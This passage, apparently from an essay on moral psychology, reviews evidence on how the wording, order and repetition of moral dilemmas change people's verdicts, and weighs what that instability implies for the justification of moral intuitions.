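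The average is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out results that were not significant, and small studies reach significance only when the gap is large. The 80% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many moral judgments in general are stable, and I would not put much weight on it.

McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, similarly criticized the philosopher Joshua May's estimates that framing effects change only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. They argued that framing effects would cast doubt on moral judgments even if those estimates were correct.

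Demaree-Cotton points out that a figure of 20% swayed could mean that everyone has a one-in-five chance of being swayed each time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. Showing each person both versions of ten different cases would come close to settling the question, though a single case would not. If everyone had a one-in-five chance on each pair, people would change their verdicts twice on average, and only about one in ten would never change. If a fixed fifth of people were always swayed, 80% would never change and the rest would change all ten times.

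### Giving one person both versions

With a within-subject design, researchers can count how many people fall into each row of the first table above. In many order experiments, each participant reads both Switch and Push but in only one order, so the comparison between orders is still between groups, even though the experiment looks within-subject.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects or properly test the argument from these effects against moral judgments. They ran a within-subject study of four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments, though this does not extend to moral judgment as a whole.

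Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also state that all earlier work on moral framing effects had used between-subject designs. This is too strong. A meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, published the same year with Sinnott-Armstrong as a co-author, includes 19 articles with within-subject designs, from which it calculates a pooled *d* of 0.67. Perhaps Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not count studies that ask people to choose between programs, as the disease problem does.

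McDonald and colleagues list questions that only this design can answer. One is whether a few people change their verdicts a great deal while most barely change theirs, or everyone changes a little. Another is whether people who are easily swayed by wording are also easily swayed by order.

Order effects are the hardest framing effects to study by testing the same person twice. A researcher can show someone the "saved" wording one week and the "die" wording the next, so the second wording is new. But if the first session asks someone to judge Nick's lie to a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend, none of the three cases will be new in the second session, whatever their order.

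### Memory, guesswork and the wish to look consistent

People who remember their first answer can repeat it, and people who notice that two questions are the same may feel obliged to answer both the same way. Lawson and colleagues found that people who saw both wordings of a risky choice together anchored on the first. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study of moral cases, gives an idea of how much people's answers change on a second look.

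In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time, and the average gap across all pairs was about one point. Everyone then judged the cases again in one of three ways.

| Second round | Inconsistent pairs that became more consistent | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Average reduction in a person's total inconsistency |
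|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time, as before | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| The two cases side by side | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Side by side, after a prompt to check their own consistency | 66% | 51% | 48% |

Random answering cannot explain the first row, because it would widen gaps as often as it narrowed them and leave the average gap unchanged. Judging the cases a second time therefore made people more consistent, even when nobody pointed out the pairs. Because participants correct themselves to some extent, a within-subject experiment on framing probably understates how far a single version would sway people who never see the other. Such an experiment can still detect the effect, since these participants had seen both cases in the first round and still rated most pairs differently.

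The prompt showed people their own first answers and asked whether they were consistent. If people mainly wanted to look consistent to the researchers, the prompt should have had a strong effect. But the share of pairs fully resolved was about the same with and without it, and the difference in total inconsistency (48% against 38%) was not statistically significant. Noticing an inconsistency seems to affect people's answers more than having the researchers see it. Even so, people left many inconsistencies they had openly recognized, and reduced others they had not recognized. The evidence is not decisive, because a side-by-side display already hints at what the researchers are looking for.

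Participants who guess the purpose may also react in other ways, such as giving the answers the researchers seem to expect, so the direction of this distortion is hard to predict. Researchers usually guard against it by separating the two versions in time and adding unrelated tasks. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) held two sessions at least 13 days apart to weaken memory and the pressure to be consistent, and filled both with unrelated tasks. Of the 169 students who came to the first session, 144 returned.

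A long interval between the two versions creates a different problem, because people also change their verdicts when the question stays the same. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) examines these changes. Unless some participants see the same version twice, researchers may mistake them for a framing effect.

Researchers can check whether seeing both versions distorts people's answers by randomizing which version each person sees first. The first session is then an ordinary between-subject experiment, in which nobody has an earlier answer to remember. If the gap between versions is much smaller once the same people have answered both, memory or the wish to be consistent has probably reduced it.

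### Two killings, judged apart and together

Showing people two cases at once can make their answers consistent, but it can also reverse which act they consider worse. Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which a person judges only one option, from joint evaluation, in which they judge two side by side, and sequential evaluation, in which they judge several one after another.

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared two sacrifices in six studies with 719 people in total. In one, the agent kills a person directly and saves many others. In the other, the agent kills a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. People rated the direct killing as morally worse when they evaluated the sacrifices separately, but as morally better when they evaluated them together.

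When different people judge the two cases, a reversal in the average ratings need not mean that anyone contradicts themselves. Someone who has read only about the direct killing has nothing to compare it with, and may use the rating scale differently from someone who has read only about the indirect one. Landy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment within subjects, and the average ratings reversed again. Differences between groups can't explain that result. But an average can reverse without any individual reversing, if those who favor the direct killing come to favor it much more strongly and the others change little.

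Their explanation, like that of Lemli and Landy, comes from research on shoppers. Some features of an option are easy to judge on their own, while others mean little without a comparison. Anyone can tell that killing a person with one's own hands is horrible, but it's harder to judge how much saving a certain number of people counts in an act's favor without another number to compare it with. Joint evaluation also takes people longer and leads them to rely less on feeling and more on quantities.

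The kind of question has a similar effect. In a matching task, researchers leave out one number and ask people to fill in the value that would make two options equally good. Suppose the direct killing saves 50 people in the standard version. Someone who says it would have to save 20 to be as acceptable as the indirect killing implicitly prefers the direct killing when it saves 50. Landy and colleagues found that people favored the direct killing more often in matching tasks than when they chose between the two killings or rated them.

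Lemli and Landy found the same pattern for treatments of an invented cancer, some of which saved more patients while others spared them a painful symptom. People favored the more effective treatment in 85% of pairs when matching and in 60% when choosing or rating. But the researchers excluded 102 of 251 participants for failing a check question in which one option was better in every respect, so these percentages cover only the more attentive participants. The pattern also appeared within subjects, and in another study people gave effectiveness more weight when they evaluated options together than when they evaluated them one after another.

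Lemli and Landy measured how prone each person was to reversals by counting the reversals they had predicted across nine pairs and subtracting those in the opposite direction. This is a cautious test of their prediction, but opposite reversals still cancel out within a person, so someone who reversed four times in each direction scores zero, the same as someone who never reversed. The results were much the same when they scored opposite reversals as zero. In Landy and colleagues' study of sacrificial dilemmas, people who trusted their intuitions more were more prone to reversals.

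These findings limit what a within-subject experiment can show about how people judge a single case. Participants always judge the second version after seeing the first, so their evaluations are never entirely separate, and the design probably draws more attention to the number of lives. Joint evaluation brings people's ratings of equivalent cases closer together, which looks like an improvement. With two different killings, though, it does more than remove mistakes, because it changes which consideration counts for more, and consistency alone can't settle whether the number of lives deserves that extra weight.

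## Studies that ask the same question again later

People sometimes change their answer to a moral question even when the order, wording and language stay the same. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking the same people the identical question again days or weeks later. They usually report test-retest reliability, the correlation between the two sets of answers. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

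### The same dilemmas a week later

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults the same five yes-or-no questions about sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, which they interpreted as high consistency. In two further studies, people made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect utilitarian responses, and those who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be more utilitarian in the other contexts too.

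These findings concern how people compare with one another. If a new wording lowered everyone's approval by two points, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer had changed. Averages can also hide changes, because a person who accepts only Switch one week and only Push the next has the same average both times.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at each answer separately. Their participants, nearly all of them British, read the same six dilemmas in three sessions, 6 to 8 days apart, and each time rated whether the agent should sacrifice one person to save the others. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with "neither" at the midpoint. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognize. Each person read the stories in the same order every time, so order effects cannot explain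 the changes in their answers between sessions.

The table compares the first two sessions, for the 288 people who completed both and passed the attention checks.

| Dilemma | Correlation | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark: make a noise that draws a shark toward one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas: divert poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
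| Footbridge: push a man in front of a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant: kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition: kill a fellow hostage so the rest can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby: smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| **Average** | **0.66** | **49%** | **14%** |

Ratings that changed moved by 1.9 points on average, and those that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6, more than half the scale. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. So in about a quarter of cases, people switched between "should", "should not" and "neither" within about a week.

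The correlation equals Helzer's, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call their result a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated people's averages over five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for six single dilemmas. Averaging each person's answers first usually cancels some random variation, so the matching figures do not show equal stability. The correlation can also be misleading about single dilemmas. Transplant had the fewest changes of any dilemma but one of the lowest correlations, because nearly everyone condemned the act and so people's answers differed little.

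On retest, twice as many people crossed the midpoint of the scale in Gas, which has the same structure as Switch, as in Footbridge. The order of the cases also affects verdicts on Switch but hardly changes verdicts on Push. The retest figures therefore fit Schwitzgebel and Cushman's suggestion that people have firmer intuitions about Push.

Forty-six percent of participants did not cross the midpoint on any dilemma, 33% did so once, 16% twice and 5% more often. If everybody had had the same chance of crossing on a given dilemma, about 41% would never have crossed, so only a little of the instability came from a group of unusually changeable people.

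### Did people change their minds for reasons?

A changed verdict is no cause for concern if the person has since thought of a better argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this explanation in three ways among the 241 people who also completed the third session.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected that when people changed a judgment for reasons, the change would last. Instead, people who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first and second sessions had about five times the odds of crossing it again on that dilemma between the second and third, compared with people who had not. Their conclusion that changes generally did not persist is too strong. A rough conversion of the odds ratio suggests that about a third of those who had crossed the midpoint crossed back a week later. By chance alone, about half would have done so, for reasons given below.

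*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same data, is more informative because it takes the direction of the changes into account. Suppose a rating is the sum of a settled view and a disturbance that is new each week, such as a mood or a careless reading. A disturbance that raises the second rating adds to the change from the first rating to the second and subtracts the same amount from the change from the second to the third. If the disturbances are equally large every week and nothing else changes, the coefficient that predicts one change from the other is −0.5. If every change is lasting and unrelated to the next, the coefficient is 0. Rehren found −0.39. On these assumptions, temporary disturbances account for about 78% of the variation in the changes, and lasting changes of view account for the rest.

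Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also expected reflective people to revise their verdicts more often. They measured openness to contrary evidence, enjoyment of thinking, and performance on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of these measures predicted whether people changed their ratings. Enjoyment of thinking and puzzle scores were weakly related to crossing the midpoint, but in opposite directions, and the enjoyment scale was too unreliable to support much of a conclusion. This is the weakest of the tests because reflective people may revise their views more readily but may also hold firmer views to begin with.

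Finally, they asked people whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with others between sessions. Almost half had, and 16% said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma as a result. These people accounted for 17% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 19% of the midpoint crossings, so they changed their ratings about as often as everybody else. People's reports about their own thinking are often inaccurate, but this result does not support the idea that reasons caused most of the changes.

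Growing confidence doesn't explain the changes either. If people had become surer of their views, their second ratings should have been more extreme than their first. But only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the scale were toward a more extreme rating.

### Moral questionnaires over months and years

Sacrificial dilemmas set strong moral considerations against each other, so people's answers to them might be unusually likely to change. To check, Rehren compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires that ask for agreement with general statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire includes "You have an obligation to help those who have helped you." The questionnaire figures come from studies by Graham and colleagues (2011), Curry and colleagues (2019)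 and Hatemi and colleagues (2019).

| Questionnaire and study | People | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations, Graham and colleagues | 123 | 37 days | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, Curry and colleagues | 137 | 1 month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 |
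| Morality-as-Cooperation, Curry and colleagues | 137 | 1 month | 0.66 to 0.87 |

The ranges cover the different moral topics in each questionnaire. Older interviews and tests of moral reasoning have figures from 0.44 to 0.72. The dilemmas' 0.66 is within the overall span of these figures, but below every figure in three of the table's five rows. By convention, psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate. In Hatemi's data, between 13% and 20% of answers switched between agreement and disagreement over two and a half years, similar to the 14% for dilemmas over a week.

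Rehren concludes that answers to dilemmas are no less stable than other moral judgments, but the time between answers differed greatly. If answers to dilemmas change as much in a week as answers to general statements do in two and a half years, answers to dilemmas may well be less stable. Alternatively, most of the change in both may be random variation that is already present after a few days and does not grow. Testing which explanation is right would require asking the same people both kinds of question at the same intervals.

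Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Moralized Rationality*, a paper on how far people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter, reports that people's first and second scores on its questionnaire correlated at 0.75 when they retook it after two months and at 0.79 when they retook it after four. If people's views had been drifting, the correlation should have been lower after four months. However, these were two separate groups of about 100 people, and the questionnaire combines many items, which makes it more stable than a single dilemma.

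In five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics, reported in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, Luttrell and Togans (2020) found that attitudes people saw as more moral were more stable. Most people have held their attitudes to familiar public issues for years, but they may never have considered diverting poisonous gas until an experimenter asked them about it.

### Choosing the same kidney patient again

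With only two sessions, a person who has changed their answer looks the same as one who keeps going back and forth. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions of the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them, and how long they had been waiting.

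Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognize. They measured response instability, the share of presentations on which a person did not make their most frequent choice.

When nearly all participants agreed about a pair, instability was 1% or less. For controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report instability of 10 to 18% in their abstract, but the figures for individual pairs range from 10 to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people analyzed in the second study were stable on every repeated pair.

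These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in the dilemmas. Someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time has an instability of 14%, but two of their answers picked at random will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If the instability is concentrated in a few people who choose at random, the share of answers that differ falls toward 14%. An instability of 14% therefore means that between 14% and 24% of people change their answer from one occasion to the next.

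Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much either. The patients in one pair differed on all five features, but answers were 99% stable because almost every feature favored the same patient.

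The best predictor was how close the participant judged the two patients to be. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using a model that adds up the weighted differences between the patients. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of choosing patient A.

- A score of 0 means that the person is equally likely to choose either patient.
- A score of 0.5 means a 62% chance of choosing A.
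- A score of 3 means a 95% chance of choosing A.

For controversial pairs, people's choices were more stable when their scores were further from 0 (a rank correlation of 0.54). Someone who thinks the patients have equally good claims may choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without having changed their view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

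The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The small difference exaggerates how inconsistent people are, because the researchers fitted each same-person model to only one session but the models of different people to all their sessions, and models fitted to less data are less accurate. Even for a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly, two models agreed on only 89% of pairs. The gap of about nine points between that figure and real people's 80% is a better measure of how much their choices varied.

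### A larger study and the question of drift

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney design with more people and fewer sessions. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Six pairs of patients were repeated twice in each session. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs and was higher when more features favored each patient.

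The highest figure is closer to guessing than it looks. Someone who answered the question six times by tossing a coin would usually give one answer more often than the other, and the measure would treat that as their preferred answer. They would therefore appear 34% unstable on average, not 50%.

Keswani and colleagues found that people's choices were less stable when they faced difficult pairs, weighed more features or took longer, and they argue that the changes are therefore not just random noise. The association with difficulty does not support this, because random variation would produce it too. In the model above, choices near a score of 0 vary the most even though the person's weights never change.

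The evidence for drift, a gradual change in how people decide, is mixed. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Three sessions were typically spread over about four days and five over about eight, so there was little time for views to develop.

Keswani and colleagues also sorted people into four groups by how stable their answers and fitted models were. People with stable answers gradually relied more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they cared about, or tired and looking for a shortcut. In the group of 153 people who were unstable on both measures, the models' weights appeared to move further from their starting point with each session. But this distance was the sum of the changes between consecutive sessions, so it could only increase.

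Their prediction results are better evidence of drift. They trained models on some of people's choices and tested them on others. The models made more errors on the group that was unstable on both measures than on the group that was stable on both. The gap was 16 percentage points when each person had their own model and 5 points when one language model learned from everyone's answers. Random variation alone would raise the error rate by the same amount however long after training the researchers tested the model. In the unstable group, errors increased significantly with the number of choices since training in three of the four comparisons, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. Some people's way of choosing therefore seemed to change, whether because of new views or fatigue.

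### Slips, wavering and changes of view

When someone answers A in one session and B in the next, the change may be a measurement error, such as misreading the story or clicking the wrong button. The person may also be wavering between options that seem about equally good, so that small influences decide the answer, or may have changed their view in a lasting way. These causes can't be distinguished from two answers alone, but they produce different patterns over more sessions.

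| Cause | Typical answers in six sessions | Where it happens | What a longer gap does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A A B A A A | In easy and difficult cases alike | No further effect |
| Wavering | A B B A B A | Mostly where the options seem close | No further effect |
| Change of view | A A A B B B | Wherever a person finds a new reason or value | Later answers agree less with the early ones |

With both slips and wavering, a person's chance of answering A stays the same, so half of all changes between two sessions will be undone in the next. This is true even of slips, because each slip causes a change away from the usual answer, which is undone, and a change back, which lasts. Few changes of view are undone. In the dilemma study, about a third of changes were undone and the coefficient was −0.39. Both figures suggest that most changes were temporary but some were changes of view.

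Easy cases help to separate slips from wavering. In the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer in at most 1% of presentations for obvious choices and 10 to 14% for controversial ones. In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, the rate ranged from 6% for the most stable pair to 20% for the least stable. If slips are as common in easy cases as in difficult ones, they can explain only a small part of the instability in difficult cases in Boerstler's studies, and at most about a third of it in Keswani's. But a slip may be harder to spot in a difficult case, for example when someone overlooks a feature that would have decided a close choice.

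Moods and other influences that vary from day to day should make two answers in the same session agree more often than two answers in different sessions. Researchers can look for these effects by repeating a question within each session as well as across sessions.

Asking the same question again later can detect a real change of view. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before judging it again. One version of the chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from outcomes. Immediately afterward, people who had talked to the chatbot that argued from rules showed more concern for rules (*d* = 0.90) and less concern for outcomes (*d* = 0.98) than the other group. Two weeks later, with no further discussion, the differences were still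 0.53 and 0.73. People may have remembered some of their answers, but most of the shift lasted, as one would expect if the arguments had changed their views.

Sociologists have studied whether changes in social attitudes last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two models using 183 questions from an American survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. In the first model, people update their beliefs as they meet new information. In the second, early experience fixes their dispositions and later departures are temporary. The results were complex, but fitted the second model somewhat better. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), studies that follow people for a short time tend to find little lasting change, while longer ones find that attitudes change after major life events. Studies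 that repeat dilemmas or kidney choices over two weeks could easily miss slow changes of this kind.

### People who drop out

All of these studies lost many participants, either because people stopped taking part or because they failed attention checks.

| Study | Recruited | Analyzed | Completed every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, six dilemmas | 461 | 288 for two sessions | 241 |
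| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 82 | 52 | 29 |
| Keswani and colleagues | 1,410 | 404 | 132 |

The figures in the last column cover only people who passed the checks (first and last rows) or who answered all 600 questions (the other two rows).

Participants who remained in these studies were probably more careful than those who left, so the published figures may understate how unstable ordinary respondents' answers are. Removing inattentive people makes sense for measuring how stable moral views are, but less sense for measuring how reliable the answers in a typical survey are, because most surveys include people who would not have come back.

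Dropout can also create false trends. If changeable people leave early, the remaining group will look more stable with each session even if nobody has become more consistent. This did not happen between the second and third sessions of the dilemma study, because Rehren followed the same 241 people throughout. The correlation between their verdicts rose from 0.67 for the first two sessions to 0.74 for the last two, so they either became more settled in their verdicts or remembered them better. The comparison does not cover people who left before the second session.

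### The baseline for framing studies

Suppose a researcher shows people two wordings of a yes-or-no dilemma a week apart, and 14% change their answer, in either direction. That figure alone doesn't show that the wording swayed anyone, because some people may change their answer even when the wording stays the same. If 14% also change their answer to an unchanged question, the experiment has found no framing effect.

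Suppose a person has a chance *q1* of saying yes to the first version and *q2* of saying yes to the second, and does not remember their earlier answer. Their chance of answering the two versions differently is *q1*(1 − *q2*) + *q2*(1 − *q1*). Their chance of changing their answer when asked the same version twice is 2*q1*(1 − *q1*) for the first version and 2*q2*(1 − *q2*) for the second. The right comparison is between the chance of answering the two versions differently and the average of the two same-version chances. The difference is (*q1* − *q2*)², which is zero only if the version makes no difference to that person's chance of saying yes.

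The table applies this to three imaginary groups of 100 people.

| Group | Yes to version 1 | Yes to version 2 | Change answer, same version | Change answer, different versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people answer at random and the rest never change | 50% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Everyone is undecided, but more inclined to say yes to version 2 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| 20 people say yes only to version 2 and the rest never change | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

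The first group shows no framing effect, although 14% of people give different answers to the two versions. The other two groups have the same 20-point framing effect, but the retest figures show that it is spread over everyone in the second group and confined to a fifth of the people in the third. Researchers can therefore answer Demaree-Cotton's question about what her 20% figure means by repeating the same version.

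To measure this baseline, an experimenter can randomly assign people to four sequences: version 1 twice, version 2 twice, version 1 then 2, and version 2 then 1, with the same interval in each. People may recognize an identical question more easily than a reworded one and repeat their answer, which would lower the baseline and make the framing effect look larger than it is. Changing names and other incidental details in every sequence can help prevent this.

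Knowing how much people's answers change when they are asked the same question again is even more important for ratings than for yes-or-no answers. *Fallible but improvable* found that ratings of morally equivalent cases differed by about one point on average on a six-point scale. In the dilemma study, ratings of the same case changed by just under one point on average on a seven-point scale. Those ratings were a week apart, so they probably varied more than they would have within one sitting. Even so, a good part of the apparent inconsistency between equivalent cases could be ordinary variation in how people answer any question twice.

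Between-subject experiments do not need the same correction. Random changes in people's answers affect both groups alike, so they cannot explain why the group that sees Push first gives Switch a lower average rating. They do widen the spread of ratings, which makes *d* smaller. If the retest correlation is 0.66, about a third of the variance in ratings is temporary. Without this temporary variation, the drop of 0.60 standard deviations that Mihailov and colleagues found for Switch would be about 0.74.

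## What instability implies about the reliability of moral judgments

Someone who accepts Switch when it comes first, but would have condemned it after Push, is wrong under one of the two orders, because the order of the stories doesn't change whether turning the trolley is permissible. We can know this without knowing which verdict is correct. In *Framing Moral Intuitions*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) built a four-premise argument on results of this kind, using "moral intuition" to mean a strong, immediate moral belief.

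1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from inference.
2. Intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. Many circumstances subject moral intuitions to framing effects.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
5. Moral intuitions in those circumstances therefore need support from inference.

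Critics use framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. Intuitionists disagree about what justifies these beliefs. For William Tolhurst, a belief is justified if it strikes someone as true and they have no reason to doubt it. Russ Shafer-Landau requires that a reliable process produce the belief, and Robert Audi requires a certain kind of reflection. Framing effects threaten all three accounts because they give people a reason to doubt their moral beliefs, suggest that the process behind those beliefs is unreliable, and persist after at least the brief reflection that experimenters have tested.

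The conclusion is weaker than moral skepticism, because a belief that needs support may well have it. It also applies only where framing effects occur. To reach his broader claim that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially", Sinnott-Armstrong adds that anyone who knows the evidence should assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. They may exempt a particular intuition only if they have a special reason to think it less likely to be wrong than the rest, and he considers relying on such a reason a kind of inference.

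### How likely a frame is to decide the verdict

Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 but not premise 2. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. On her view, justification depends on how likely the error is. She says that a frame *determines* a belief if changing only the frame would have led the person to form an incompatible belief, and she amends two premises accordingly.

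- **2\*.** Moral intuitions are unreliable where a frame is sufficiently likely to determine them.
- **3\*.** In many circumstances, a frame is sufficiently likely to determine moral intuitions.

A list of experiments that found an effect is enough to support premise 3, but supporting 3\* requires a probability. Sinnott-Armstrong had called this probability large without estimating it. He also declined to set a cut-off, though he thought a 45% chance of error was clearly too much. Demaree-Cotton estimates that a frame determines about 20% of verdicts, which is well below 45%. She thinks 80% reliability is probably enough to justify a belief provisionally, but admits that her intuition isn't very strong.

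The two figures are hard to compare because the 20% is not an error rate. Suppose a frame would sway 20% of people on a yes-or-no question, and both versions are equally common. Half of the swayed people are wrong at any one time, so framing alone makes 10% of the verdicts false. The other 80% might all be right or all be wrong, so reliability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people can be consistently incorrect, and adds that framing effects alone could never show intuitions to be less than 50% reliable.

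Disagreement unrelated to framing can reduce the reliability of moral judgments as much as framing does. In Haidt and Baron's car story, 88% of people gave the majority verdict in one order and 66% in the other. If there is a correct answer, then averaged over the two orders at least 23% of answers were wrong, and framing may account for as few as 11 of those 23 percentage points.

The same threshold of reliability may not suit every belief. A one-in-five chance of being swayed may not matter much when someone judges a film character, but it matters a great deal when a juror decides on a verdict. Demaree-Cotton considers whether moral beliefs must meet a higher standard because they are so important, and replies that Sinnott-Armstrong would have to argue for this. She also suggests that errors might be more tolerable if framing only made people too reluctant to approve of permissible acts.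 But in Switch, being too cautious means that four more people die.

Several frames may also act at once outside the laboratory. If each of three frames independently had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, none of them would determine the verdict in only about 51% of cases. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection herself and says that nobody had tested how such frames combine, so they might reinforce one another or cancel out.

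Demaree-Cotton has since become less sure of the test itself. In *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, she calls it a "tempting" assumption that a belief comes from a defective process if it would have been different without some irrelevant factor, and notes that she had relied on such an analysis. A detective may find the decisive letter only because somebody left a drawer open, but the letter is still good evidence. Something similar could be true of a reader who notices the victim in Switch only because Push came first.

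### Which judgments the evidence covers

Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, pose a "debunker's dilemma" for any sweeping argument against moral beliefs. Either the suspect factor is not a main basis for people's beliefs, or it is but does not make them unjustified. Wording and order are plainly bad grounds for a moral judgment, so the question is whether they are a main basis for people's judgments. Most people who condemn Push seem to do so because of what happens to the man, whichever story they read first.

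McDonald and colleagues think that framing effects would be a problem even if May were right that they are small. One defense of this view is that people can't tell which of their own judgments a frame has changed. According to *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, Rini made an argument of this kind in 2013. Similarly, if a fifth of the banknotes in a till are forged and nobody knows which, the shopkeeper has a reason to check every note, although most are good.

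This defense fails if we can tell which judgments are reliable, and confidence may be one sign. Andow cites research by Jennifer Wright in which people's confidence predicted which cases would get stable answers. But philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that their opinions were stable were as susceptible to order effects as the rest, so people may be better at recognizing clear cases than at judging how stable their own opinions are.

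Agreement is another sign that a judgment is stable. In the kidney studies, people almost never departed from their usual answer when nearly everyone preferred the same patient. Demaree-Cotton expects everyday moral judgments to be stable too, since research outside ethics finds that framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake. Trolley dilemmas are unusual and hard, so the experiments may overstate the instability of moral judgment in general. Shafer-Landau, for example, insists that no change of wording or context would shift his belief that it is wrong to torture a child deliberately. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be very surprising if he were wrong.

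Stable judgments tend to be less useful for choosing between moral theories. Almost every theory condemns torturing a child, for example. The cases that separate the doctrine of double effect from its rivals are ones like Loop, where people's answers depend on what they read beforehand. Push is a partial exception, since its ratings change little with order and it counts against simple forms of utilitarianism. Widespread agreement also doesn't prove a judgment right, because large majorities have held moral views that later generations rejected.

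Sinnott-Armstrong can accept that some judgments are safe. He would reply that someone who trusts a judgment *because* it belongs to a stable class is now relying on an inference, which is all he said was needed. Demaree-Cotton thinks this confuses removing a reason for doubt with inferring the judgment itself. Someone who sees that a wall is white may also check that they aren't wearing tinted glasses, but they couldn't infer the wall's color from the absence of glasses. Similarly, learning that framing effects are weak doesn't give anyone a premise from which to infer that turning the trolley is wrong.

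Her distinction is sound, but it defends intuitionism more than it defends any particular moral judgment. A person who knows about framing effects still has to make the check, whether or not it counts as inference. By 2021, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong were claiming only that the evidence counts against some moral judgments.

### Whether the argument spreads to all judgment

Horne and Livengood object that the argument from order effects threatens perception and memory too. In an example from the lecture notes, people judge an object to be nearer when another person in the scene could reach it, although that person's reach has no bearing on the distance. Few would conclude from this that nobody can judge distance by sight.

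Demaree-Cotton's amendment largely avoids this problem by making reliability depend on the size of the effect. A bias that adds a few centimeters to estimates of distance leaves most beliefs about distance intact, but a bias that reverses half the verdicts on a moral case undermines those verdicts. The amended argument therefore cannot be used to reject moral intuitions as a whole. It has to be made case by case, using figures that are seldom available.

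People can check a perceived distance with a tape measure, but they have no comparable way to check a moral intuition. This difference explains why framing effects seem more alarming in ethics than in perception. But using it to defend the original argument changes that argument. If moral intuitions are unjustified because nothing independent can confirm them, they would be unjustified even if no experimenter had ever found a framing effect.

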